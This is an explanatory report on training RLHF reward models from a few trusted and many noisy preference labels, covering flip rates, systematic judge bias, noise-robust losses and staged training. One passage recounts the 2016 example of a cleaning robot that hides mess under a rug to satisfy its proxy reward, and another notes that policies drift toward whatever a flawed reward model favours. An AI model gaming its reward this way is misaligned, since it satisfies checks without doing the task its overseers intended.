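# Training reward models from a few trusted labels and many noisy ones

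## Reward models and the two kinds of label

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers to prompts, where each score is meant to predict how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a rule. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful reply, but most readers can pick the better of two replies. The reward model learns from a limited number of these judgments to score any answer, and developers then train a language model, called the policy, to give answers that score well.

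Verdicts vary widely in price and quality. A specialist who checks both answers carefully is usually right but expensive. Crowd workers, visitors voting on a website and other language models provide verdicts for cents or for free, but make more mistakes. A developer can typically afford a few careful verdicts and a very large number of cheap ones, and has to decide how to train one reward model on both.

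### From comparisons to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the reward model its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They were training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, which takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could score. So they showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, asked which clip was better, fitted a reward function to the answers and used that function to train the agents. The contractors judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. In a separate experiment, about an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

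With language models the unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt with two answers and a label saying which is better. The reward model is usually a language model itself. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common construction, in which a small extra layer reads the network's final internal state and outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores to labels:

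P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted probability of one half of being preferred. When one scores much higher, its probability is close to one. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

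Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, so it predicts that A wins with probability 0.73. If A is labeled the winner, the loss is 0.31. If B is labeled the winner, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient on the two scores is almost three times as large, in the opposite direction. The larger update is sensible when the label is right, but a wrong label weakens a correct ranking more than a correct label would have strengthened it.

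This loss does not account for mistaken labels. Christiano and colleagues partly accounted for them by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is plainly better. Under that assumption, the predicted probability cannot exceed 0.95, and a single odd label adds less to the loss.

### From scores to a policy

Once the reward model is ready, the developers sample answers from the policy, score them, and adjust the policy to increase

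average score − β × (divergence of the policy from a reference policy)

The reference is normally the language model before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from the reference's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

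The penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward model but doesn't correct the model's errors. Optimisation favours whatever raises the score, so if the reward model learned from its labels to score longer answers higher, the policy will drift towards long answers until the penalty, weighted by β, outweighs any further gain in score.

Rafailov and colleagues propose direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. DPO replaces the reward r in the Bradley-Terry loss with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for an answer. It therefore fits a reward model implicitly from the same labels, and is equally exposed to their mistakes.

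### Why cheap labels are hard to do without

Reward models improve with more data, and so do the policies trained on them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports running the same reinforcement learning on an image generator with three versions of one reward model, taken after roughly 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 human votes. With each larger number of votes, the trained generator beat its starting version more often. Three points from a single training run are weak evidence for a general law, but the direction is what one would expect.

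According to Lambert, a human preference label in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from an AI judge (a language model prompted to say which answer is better) costs less than a cent. At those prices, 500,000 labels cost at least $500,000 from people and under $5,000 from an AI judge.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is the reverse. People disagree with one another and get tired, but their errors tend to scatter, whereas a language model repeats the same mistake wherever the same feature appears. The rule is useful, but this report divides labels into trusted and noisy, which doesn't quite match the split between human and machine. A trusted label, which many papers call a "clean label", is an expensive label that the training procedure treats as correct, such as an expert's checked verdict.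 A noisy label is a cheap one that may be wrong, whether it comes from a hurried crowd worker, a forum vote or an AI judge.

Large projects already use both kinds of label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of openly released reward models, assembled 40 million preference pairs. People verified some of the pairs under a strict protocol, and their preferences guided AI judges on the rest. The project kept 26 million pairs.

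### The two-set problem and its layouts

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses n for the number of preference pairs with human labels and N for the number with labels from an AI judge. N is larger than n, usually much larger. In the general problem, the human labels can be any trusted labels and the AI labels any noisy ones. The aim is to train a reward model that predicts the trusted labels on new pairs. Predicting the noisy labels well has no value in itself, because a model could do that by learning the judge's errors.

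When a reward model is trained on 1,000 trusted labels and 20,000 noisy ones pooled together, the trusted labels make up less than 5% of the data and have about that share of influence on the result. Xia and colleagues warn that such pooling does not, in general, remove a judge's bias. Doing better requires using the trusted labels differently from the noisy ones, and the ways to do this depend on which pairs have which labels.

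Often the two sets are disjoint, meaning that no pair has both kinds of label. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses disjoint sets. Its noisy set holds 155,577 votes by users of Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. One of its target sets holds 6,796 preferences in mathematics, science and coding, which come from qualified human labellers or from programs that check the answer. Another holds 3,000 curated Arena votes on specialist prompts. With disjoint sets, a developer can train on the noisy labels first and the trusted ones afterwards, as *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) does for simple classification tasks. The developer can also use the trusted set to judge which noisy examples help. But because no pair has both labels, the developer cannot see the noisy labeller's mistakes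 directly, and has to estimate the flip rate indirectly. The flip rate is the probability that a noisy label is the reverse of the trusted one.

A doubly labelled pair has both a trusted and a noisy label. With a few hundred of these, a developer can count how many noisy labels are flipped, see whether the flips cluster (on long answers or mathematics, say), and estimate how far the noisy labels shift the training loss. Xia and colleagues get such pairs by also running the AI judge over the human-labelled pairs, then measure the gap. If the trusted and noisy labels cover different pairs, this takes little effort as long as the judge that produced the noisy labels is still available. It is harder with old crowd votes, because the original voters are no longer available and a new crowd may err differently.

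Some projects also have a pool of unlabelled pairs. These are very easy to produce, because the policy can write two answers to any prompt. A model trained on the labelled pairs can predict labels for the pool, and training can continue on those predictions. The developer can also choose pairs from the pool to send to the expert next. The pool itself contains no judgements about which answer is better, so the predicted labels rely entirely on the judgements in the labelled pairs.

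### Where the problem came from

The problem entered the AI safety literature as "scalable oversight". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. They instead use signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The robot can satisfy these without doing the job, for instance by hiding a mess under the rug. As one remedy, Amodei and colleagues suggest combining a limited number of evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect substitute, and learning when the substitute is valid.

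They frame this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small share of episodes but has to do well on all of them. The baseline agent ignores the unlabelled episodes and so learns slowly. As a first experiment, they propose showing the agent its reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task and checking whether it learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward on every episode. This is the unlabelled-pool layout, and *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) applies it to agents that learn from logged data, with as few human reward annotations as possible.

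"Scalable oversight" has since expanded to cover many other topics, including ways to help human judges reach better verdicts. Mallen and Belrose deliberately return to the 2016 meaning, the quantitative question of how to reduce the cost of good supervision.

In the same year, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) studied a similar problem from crowdsourcing theory in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*. A manager wants to find the best items in a large collection. Many raters score the items, but only some of them are reliable, and the others may collude. The manager can also rate a few items personally. The number of items the manager has to rate does not grow with the size of the collection. It depends mainly on how rare good items are and how much error the manager will accept, and halving that error roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed.

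The manager still has to rate some items, because the raters' scores alone may not show who is reliable. If fewer than half the raters are reliable, a dishonest group can reproduce the reliable raters' pattern of scores with the items shuffled, and only an outside judgement can then distinguish the two groups.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) turned this into a general framework, the semi-verified model. A learner receives a large dataset, in which an unknown fraction α of the points comes from the distribution of interest and the rest may be anything, plus a small number of verified points. Part of the motivation is that the same money can often buy either a small accurate dataset or a large unreliable one. The method produces a short list of candidate answers and uses the verified points to choose among them. Choosing among m candidates takes on the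 order of log m verified points, so going from ten candidates to a thousand only triples the number needed.

They also state that untrusted data cannot reduce the need for trusted data at all unless something is assumed about the untrusted data. Every method for combining the two kinds of label therefore assumes something about how the noisy labels go wrong, and works only as well as that assumption holds. The best achievable error rates for semi-verified learning were still an open question nine years later, according to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025).

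### A running example

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A developer has 21,000 preference pairs from the same source. An AI judge labels all of them at $0.05 each, for a total of $1,050. An expert, whom the example assumes is always right, also labels 1,000 of them at $5 each, for a total of $5,000. The other 20,000 pairs have only the judge's label. Expert labels for every pair would have cost $105,000.

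In 70% of all pairs the longer answer is truly better. The judge is wrong on 20% of pairs overall, and it comes in two versions. The random-error judge is wrong on 20% of pairs whatever their length. The length-biased judge is wrong on only 5% of the pairs where the longer answer is better, but on 55% of the pairs where the shorter one is. Since 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 55% = 20%, its overall accuracy is the same. Among the 20,000 pairs the expected numbers of wrong labels are these:

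| | Longer answer better (14,000 pairs) | Shorter answer better (6,000 pairs) | All 20,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-error judge | 2,800 | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| Length-biased judge | 700 | 3,300 | 4,000 |

A developer who compares the judge with the expert on the 1,000 doubly labelled pairs will find about 200 disagreements in either case, but can tell the two cases apart by splitting the pairs by length. Among the roughly 300 pairs where the expert chose the shorter answer, the random-error judge is wrong about 60 times and the length-biased judge about 165 times.

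The two judges differ widely in α, the term Charikar and colleagues use for the fraction of the data that is an honest sample. An honest sample has to keep the true mix, with the longer answer better in 70% of pairs. The random-error judge's 20,000 labels in principle include 16,000 correct ones with that mix, so α is 0.8. The length-biased judge also gets 16,000 labels right, but only 2,700 of them are on pairs where the shorter answer is better. Such pairs must make up 30% of an honest sample, which limits the sample to 9,000 labels and makes α 0.45. When α is below one half, it may be impossible to tell from the noisy labels alone which answer is right.

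## Random error, systematic error and disagreement

The random-error judge and the length-biased judge each get 4,000 of the 20,000 noisy labels wrong. With enough data, a reward model can average out the random-error judge's mistakes, but it learns the length-biased judge's mistakes as if they were preferences. The overall flip rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm a set of labels will do, and how the rate varies from pair to pair matters more.

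### Kinds of label error

In the simplest case, the flip rate is uniform, meaning that every label has the same chance of being wrong, regardless of the prompt and the answers. A labeller who occasionally clicks the wrong button makes errors like this, and so does the random-error judge.

The flip rate can also depend on the true label. In preference data the true label is "first answer better" or "second answer better", so the usual cause is position bias, a tendency to favour the first answer. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of pairs when the first answer is better and on 30% when the second is. A developer can turn this systematic error into random error without any trusted labels, by shuffling the order at random and not giving it to the reward model. The two rates then average out to a uniform 20%.

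More generally, the flip rate varies with the content of the prompt and the answers. Often this only means that labellers make more mistakes on hard pairs. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) simulates a labeller whose chance of error rises as the two answers get closer in quality, but who is still right more often than wrong on every pair.

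Systematic error is worse than random error because it depends on a feature of the answers and can make the wrong label the more common one. Length is the standard example. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI judges that favour wordy answers with factual errors. A judge may also favour its own answers or those of a similar model. Shuffling the order of the answers doesn't remove either bias, because length and style remain in the text the reward model reads.

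With adversarial labels, someone chooses which labels to flip. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of annotators for a content-moderation system who deliberately mark hate speech as acceptable. A flip rate describes such labels poorly, because the attacker can put the errors where they do the most damage.

Honest disagreement between labelers looks the same in the data as error, but it isn't error. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows a pair of answers to a user who wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Ten reward models scored the two answers almost identically, with an average difference of 0.0027. If readers split evenly on such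 a pair, equal scores are correct, and a vote for either answer accurately reflects one reader's preference.

### What uniform flips do

Let p be the probability that a careful labeller prefers answer A to answer B, and let e be a uniform flip rate. A noisy label can favour A in two ways. Either the careful label is A and stays that way, with probability (1 − e)p, or the careful label is B and flips, with probability e(1 − p). Adding these gives

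noisy p = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

noisy p − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

When e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive. The answer that most careful labellers prefer is then also the answer that most noisy labels favour, so the order of the two answers survives. The score difference does not. With enough data, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss fits the noisy probability, and the fitted difference is smaller than the true one. With e = 0.2:

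| True score difference | True p | Noisy p | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.32 |

Large score differences shrink most. The fitted difference cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, however bad the worse answer is. When the developer trains the policy under the divergence penalty, the compressed scores therefore reward it too little for avoiding a terrible answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the formula that undoes the compression when the error rate e is known.

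Random flips also make labels less informative. If careful labellers split 60 to 40 on a pair, the lead over an even split is 0.10, and a flip rate of e = 0.2 shrinks it to 0.06. Estimating the split with a standard error of half the lead then takes about 278 noisy labels, compared with 100 careful ones. For near-even pairs, the number of labels needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. On such pairs, the random-error judge's 20,000 labels are therefore about as informative as 7,200 correct ones. The judge's labels cost $1,000, while 7,200 expert labels would cost $36,000, so noisy labels are much cheaper for the same information as long as their errors are random.

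In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version for classifiers. They define the relative signal strength as the noisy lead divided by the true lead, (noisy p − ½)/(p − ½). For uniform flips it equals 1 − 2e everywhere. The classifier's excess error falls in proportion to 1/(signal strength × √n), where n is the number of labels, so the number of labels needed for a given error again grows as 1/(signal strength)². They also prove that plain training, which ignores the noise, comes close to the best guarantee possible from noisy labels alone. Their result is about picking the right class, so for a reward model it covers the order of two answers but does not correct the compressed differences.

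Experiments fit the formula. Gao and colleagues trained a small language model with DPO on labels from simulated labellers, and measured how often its answers beat the starting model's (the win rate). Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Papers often quote the larger loss but omit that it applies only at high flip rates.

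Near-even pairs would make learning harder even if no labels were flipped. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret, the true reward lost by choosing the answer that the model scores highest. If the best answer is clearly preferred on nearly every prompt, the bound falls almost in proportion to the model's squared error. Otherwise, it falls only in proportion to the cube root of the squared error, so cutting that error by a factor of 1,000 lowers the bound by a factor of 10.

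### Where most of the labels are wrong

The length-biased judge wrongly favours the longer answer on 55% of the pairs whose shorter answer is better, and correctly favours it on 95% of the other pairs. An ideal reward model, with unlimited data and able to tell the two kinds of pair apart from their content, would score the longer answer higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2, on the first kind and by 2.9 on the second. It would therefore prefer the longer answer on every pair and agree with the expert 70% of the time, which is worse than the 80% accuracy of the labels it learned from. The same model trained on the random-error judge's labels would get every pair right.

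When labels on one kind of pair are wrong more often than right, collecting more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each label is wrong with probability 0.55, the majority is wrong 63% of the time with 11 labels, 84% with 101, and 99.9% with 1,001.

Zhu and colleagues show that this problem limits every method that sees only noisy labels, not just plain training. Their measure of signal strength is zero for any item where the majority of noisy labels is wrong. If such items make up a share s of the data in a two-class problem, no such method can guarantee an excess error below s/2 without further assumptions, however many labels it has. Plain training may have an excess error as high as s, as the ideal reward model does here with s = 0.3.

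Gao and colleagues simulated labellers that flipped labels at random, misjudged close pairs, or added random errors to each answer's score. They found that these three types of noise did about equal harm at equal flip rates, and concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. But none of the labellers was biased towards a feature such as length, so the experiment does not cover the case where type matters most.

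### How noisy preference data is

The common claim that 20% to 40% of open preference data is corrupted is based on how often labels disagree with some reference label. That reference often comes from another ordinary labeller, so the rates do not measure how many labels are wrong. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim in *Two Minds Better Than One*, and so do Wang, Liu and colleagues. Both cite Gao and colleagues, whose table of earlier results gives disagreement rates of 19% to 37% for human labellers, 15% to about 41% for AI judges and 21% to 37% for reward models.

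Agreement between people is ambiguous in the same way. The usual figure is 60% to 70%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trace it to 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and they report 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. At 63% agreement, the crowd workers' flip rate is 37% if the researchers are always right. If both groups are wrong equally often and independently, each group's flip rate is about 25%. If nobody makes mistakes but readers split roughly 75 to 25 on every pair, two readers will agree only 63% of the time.

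Other measurements train a model on the labels and count the labels that the model contradicts. For Anthropic's public dialogue data, a widely used set of crowd comparisons, the published figures hardly resemble one another:

| What was counted | Share of labels | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between crowd workers and researchers | 37% | Wang, Zheng and colleagues |
| Labels that ten reward models, on average, contradict | about 25% | Wang, Zheng and colleagues |
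| Labels that the error-finding program Cleanlab flags | 39% | Pan and colleagues |
| Labels that a search for rare outliers flags | 1.2% | Bukharin and colleagues |

The estimate from ten reward models has the best supporting evidence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues sorted the training pairs by how strongly the models' scores favored the human label, and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the bottom two tenths did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and reversing those labels made them useful. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 16% of the 500 held-out pairs where the scores favored that label least, and on 96% of the 500 where they favored it most. Many of the labels are therefore probably wrong, although GPT-4 is also an AI judge and may share some of the crowd's biases.

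Counting contradictions can be very misleading when the errors are systematic. The ideal model that learned from the length-biased judge contradicts all 3,400 labels that favour a shorter answer, and 2,700 of those labels are correct. Reversing all 3,400 would raise the number of wrong labels from 4,000 to 6,000. The count would also make the length-biased judge look slightly better than the random-error judge, with 17% of its labels flagged compared with 20%.

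For the same reason, a low figure is weak evidence of accuracy. Pan and colleagues, whose 2026 paper has the most recent of these estimates, also ran Cleanlab on four other datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF (which people and AI models labelled together), 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback and 47.8% of SHP. UltraFeedback's labels may be accurate, or they may only be consistent because the one AI model that produced them repeated the same preferences throughout.

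### The argument that trusted labels are necessary

These estimates disagree because different explanations of the data predict exactly the same noisy labels. Researchers who study label noise call this general problem non-identifiability.

1. From noisy labels, however many, a learner can estimate one quantity for each kind of pair: the share of labels that favour A.
2. That share depends on two unknowns, the true preference p and the flip rate e.
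3. If the flip rate can vary freely between kinds of pair, labels on other pairs do not help to find it.
4. Many combinations of p and e therefore fit equally well, and they can disagree about which answer is better.

Suppose 62% of the noisy labels for a comparison favour response A over response B. Careful labellers might split 62 to 38 if the noisy labels contain no errors, or 70 to 30 if the noisy labels have a flip rate of 20%. They might also all prefer A, with a flip rate of 38%, or all prefer B, with a flip rate of 62%. More noisy labels would make the 62% estimate more precise but would not show which of the four explanations is right. That requires information from outside the noisy labels, and a trusted label is the most direct kind.

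*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states the undisputed result that nobody can estimate both the flip rates and the true label probabilities from noisy labels without an additional assumption. A learner therefore needs trusted labels or an assumption, and people who do without trusted labels choose to make an assumption.

One option is to assume limits on how flip rates vary. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) assumes that they are the same for every item with the same true label, and that labels are right more often than wrong. Many other methods rely on "anchor points", which *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) describes as samples that are guaranteed to have clean labels. An anchor point is a trusted label if a person has checked it, but if an algorithm picked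 it, it is a guess about where the noisy labels are reliable.

Another option is to collect several noisy labels for each item, because the pattern of agreement among them provides extra information. In *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023) prove that three independent noisy labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify item-dependent flip rates, provided the labels are informative. Labels from crowd workers can be close to independent if the workers err for different reasons. Three labels from the length-biased judge are not, because it favours length every time. On a pair whose shorter answer is better, each of its votes is wrong with probability 0.55, and the majority of three votes is wrong 57% of the time.

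### Methods that use no trusted labels

Several recent methods replace trusted labels with an assumption about the errors. Wang, Liu and colleagues build the flip equation into the loss. If d is the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the loser, their loss is

loss = −log[(exp(d) + a) / (exp(d) + 1)], where a = e/(1 − e)

Apart from a constant, this is −log of the noisy probability from the flip equation, with sigmoid(d) in place of p. The ordinary loss has its largest gradient on labels that the model strongly contradicts. The corrected loss has almost no gradient on those labels, because it treats them as probable flips.

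Nobody knows e in practice, so Wang, Liu and colleagues tune a by experiment. They prove that setting it too high does no harm, but the proof assumes that the true preference is always certain and that every flip rate is below one half. The true preference isn't certain when people honestly disagree, and setting e to 0.4 then makes the loss turn a 60 to 40 split into unanimity. The length-biased judge's flip rate is above one half when the shorter answer is better. In those cases, the plain loss gives the longer answer a 0.55 probability of winning. Correcting for a 20% flip rate raises that to 0.58, and correcting for 45% raises it to 1.

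In tests, their reward model picked the best of 20 answers from a language model, and GPT-5 compared the pick with the language model's default answer. On Reddit summaries with 40% of the labels flipped at random, the pick won 77.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for a reward model trained with the ordinary loss. The figures were 82.8% and 79.4% without added flips. The smaller gain without added flips is more relevant to real labelling errors, although GPT-5's judgments would not reveal a bias it shares with the labellers.

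Flipping-aware DPO uses the same loss but gives each pair its own flip rate. Xu, Ye and colleagues (*When Human Preferences Flip*, 2026) predict that rate from the answers' lengths, how improbable they are under the policy, and the gap between their implicit rewards. They prove that the estimated flip rates converge quickly to the true ones, but they assume that the preference model is already accurate, which training is supposed to achieve.

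Their tests flipped labels by a rule based on features like these. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, a one-billion-parameter model ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, against 51.9% for ordinary DPO. The rule flipped the pairs it rated most likely to flip, so the labels on those pairs were consistently wrong, and the method still recovered. This shows how much the method gains when its assumption about the errors is correct. With no added flips, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the trained policy's win rate did not improve. The method also could not represent the length-biased judge, because its length features, the average length and the absolute difference, are the same whether the label favours the longer or the shorter answer.

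Other methods look for labels that do not fit with the rest. R3M, from Bukharin and colleagues, adds a separate correction to the score difference of each pair and penalises nonzero corrections. Most corrections stay at zero, and the few nonzero ones mark suspected errors. The errors may be malicious, but the proof requires their number to grow more slowly than the dataset. A judge that is wrong on a steady 20% of pairs violates that condition. SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues, assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar items. It matches the reward model's predictions to labels on texts with similar meaning and leaves the worst-fitting share out of training. Zhang and colleagues train two reward models together, and each selects the other's training pairs by keeping those whose labels it predicts best.

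All three methods did well in their own papers' tests. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with no deliberately flipped labels, R3M raised a DPO-trained model's win rate from 59.9% to 64.1%. When Pan and colleagues flipped some of the training labels, SelectiveRM cut the squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. However, it used the internal features of an existing reward model, which already contained information about preferences. With 40% of labels flipped at random, the paired reward models of Zhang and colleagues averaged 68.2% accuracy across several test sets, compared with 63.4% for a standard reward model.

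Bukharin and colleagues also tested a systematic bias, using simulated robots and a short-sighted labeller that gave too much weight to the end of each clip. R3M beat the ordinary loss in all nine comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.22 on a scale where 1 is the return from training on the true reward. Rejecting labels that fit badly can therefore help against some systematic errors, but only while the model still learns its main pattern from the correct labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when errors imitate the regularities of correct labels. The length-biased judge's errors imitate them on pairs whose shorter answer is better, where the 2,700 correct labels are the ones that fit badly.

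## Training on noisy comparisons first and trusted ones last

The simplest way to give trusted labels more influence is to train the reward model on all the noisy comparisons first, then continue training it on the trusted ones alone. In the running example, pooling the length-biased judge's 20,000 labels with the expert's 1,000 would not be enough. Among pairs whose shorter answer is better, the pool would contain 3,300 wrong labels and about 3,000 correct ones (2,700 from the judge and 300 from the expert). Because most of these labels are wrong, a model that fits the pool well would still score the longer answer higher. If the developer instead trains on the expert's labels alone at the end, every label in that stage is correct.

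### The three stages

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) set out the recipe for language models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They call the middle stage preference model pre-training, where "preference model" is another name for a reward model.

1. Train a language model to predict ordinary text. It picks up grammar, facts and some reasoning, but nobody has told it which answers people prefer.
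2. Add the scoring layer and train the whole network on a large set of noisy comparisons. Askell and colleagues made one pass over millions of pairs, at a tenth of the first stage's learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each batch of examples moves the network's weights.
3. Continue on the trusted comparisons, typically thousands to tens of thousands of pairs, at a hundredth of the original learning rate.

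The noisy stage is meant to teach the model features that separate good answers from bad ones, such as whether an answer addresses the question or whether its code would run. Forum voters and experts may weigh these features differently, but both respond to them. A thousand expert labels are too few for the model to learn such features from scratch, but they may be enough to reweight features it has already learned.

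The trusted stage then has to remove biases that come only from the noisy source, such as a bias towards long answers. It uses a low learning rate because a high one, or too many passes, would make the network memorise the few trusted pairs and lose what it learned from the many noisy ones. But if the rate is too low, the noisy source's biases remain. A developer can tune the rate by holding back some trusted pairs and measuring accuracy on them.

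Mallen and Belrose have since used the same training order to study how to divide a labelling budget, and Driss and colleagues have used it as a baseline for a method that weights the noisy examples instead.

### Forum votes as a first lesson

Askell and colleagues took their noisy labels from public websites. They collected 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Both answers in a pair addressed the same question, and the one with more votes was treated as better, with a bonus if the person who asked had accepted it. They also collected 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, which they compared by votes, and 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, which matched passages that editors had restored with the suspected vandalism the editors had removed.

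They then fine-tuned the models on seven other datasets: human comparisons of summaries, a test of common sense and five sets of ethical judgements. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the noisy website stage clearly raised average accuracy for models above about one billion parameters, but did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. Only the summaries closely resemble the preference pairs that developers use for chatbots, so the averages are better evidence about transfer in general than about chatbots.

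Askell and colleagues got better transfer from the noisy stage by replacing each comparison "A beats B" with two others. In one, A tagged "good" beats A tagged "bad", and in the other, B tagged "bad" beats B tagged "good". The model then learns to sort answers into good and bad without ranking them all on one scale. On average, this raised accuracy by five percentage points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and by two points after fine-tuning on 5,000.

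Their explanation is that a detailed ranking can interfere with later fine-tuning. If the trusted labels order the answers differently, fine-tuning has to undo the old ranking before it can teach the new one. A coarse division into good and bad leaves less to undo.

A test of this idea used 676 two-letter symbols in an arbitrary order. Each model trained first on a version of the order with some number of random swaps, then was fine-tuned on the original. Models needed more fine-tuning pairs as the number of swaps grew, and beyond a certain point they did worse than they would have without the first stage, so a noisy stage can do harm if its ranking is far enough from the trusted one. Training first on the coarse division worked about as well as training first on a moderately scrambled ranking.

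The loss function in the noisy stage also mattered. With the preference loss alone, the noisy stage helped when there were few fine-tuning pairs, but when there were more, the model did worse than one that had skipped the stage. Adding a second loss for predicting the text of the better answer made transfer consistently good. Askell and colleagues suspect that the preference loss alone teaches the model to rely on trivial features, such as length or the frequency of certain words, and that predicting text keeps it attending to content. They did not test this directly, but it fits later findings about length.

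Anthropic trained the reward models for its 2022 assistant in the same three stages, using data from the same three websites in the second and roughly 160,000 comparisons by crowd workers in the third. Even these last comparisons were noisy, since the crowd workers often disagreed with Anthropic's own researchers. This order of training only requires the final labels to be better or more relevant than the earlier ones.

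### WorldPM: fifteen million forum pairs

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the noisy stage on a much larger scale. They first compared three sites by training a separate seven-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, the Stack Exchange model scored 84.4%, the Reddit model 77.0% and the Quora model 69.0%. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 83.3%, although most of the test is not about mathematics, so it had evidently learned something more general than knowledge of the topic.

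Filtering the labels helped much less for Stack Exchange, the better source, than for Quora. When Wang, Lin and colleagues dropped every pair whose label an existing reward model contradicted, the Quora score rose from 69.0% to 85.4%, but the Stack Exchange score rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%. They chose not to filter the Stack Exchange votes, arguing that such filtering mainly trains a new model to copy the old one's preferences.

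They then trained models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair once. Before any fine-tuning, the effect of more data depended on the kind of test:

- On tests with planted flaws, such as a well-written answer that contains an error or misses the question, the loss fell steadily for models of every size.
- On tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion model improved throughout. The 7-billion model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the 1.5-billion model improved on none.
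- On tests of subjective preference, no model kept improving. The loss soon levelled off or began to rise.

Wang, Lin and colleagues explain the third result largely by style. As training went on, the models' predictions depended less on answers' length and formatting, while the labels in some tests still favored longer, more formatted answers. They checked this explanation by adjusting the scores for length and formatting, which changed the results a good deal on labels from Arena's voters and GPT-4 but hardly at all on expert labels.

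Style is only a partial explanation. More training data also didn't help on the expert-labelled test, where style made little difference, and adjusting for style did not make scores on the other two tests improve with more data. Wang, Lin and colleagues call this an open question and suspect that forum users' preferences conflict with the test labels in other ways. Votes on technical questions may contain little information about what people want from a chatbot's tone or level of detail.

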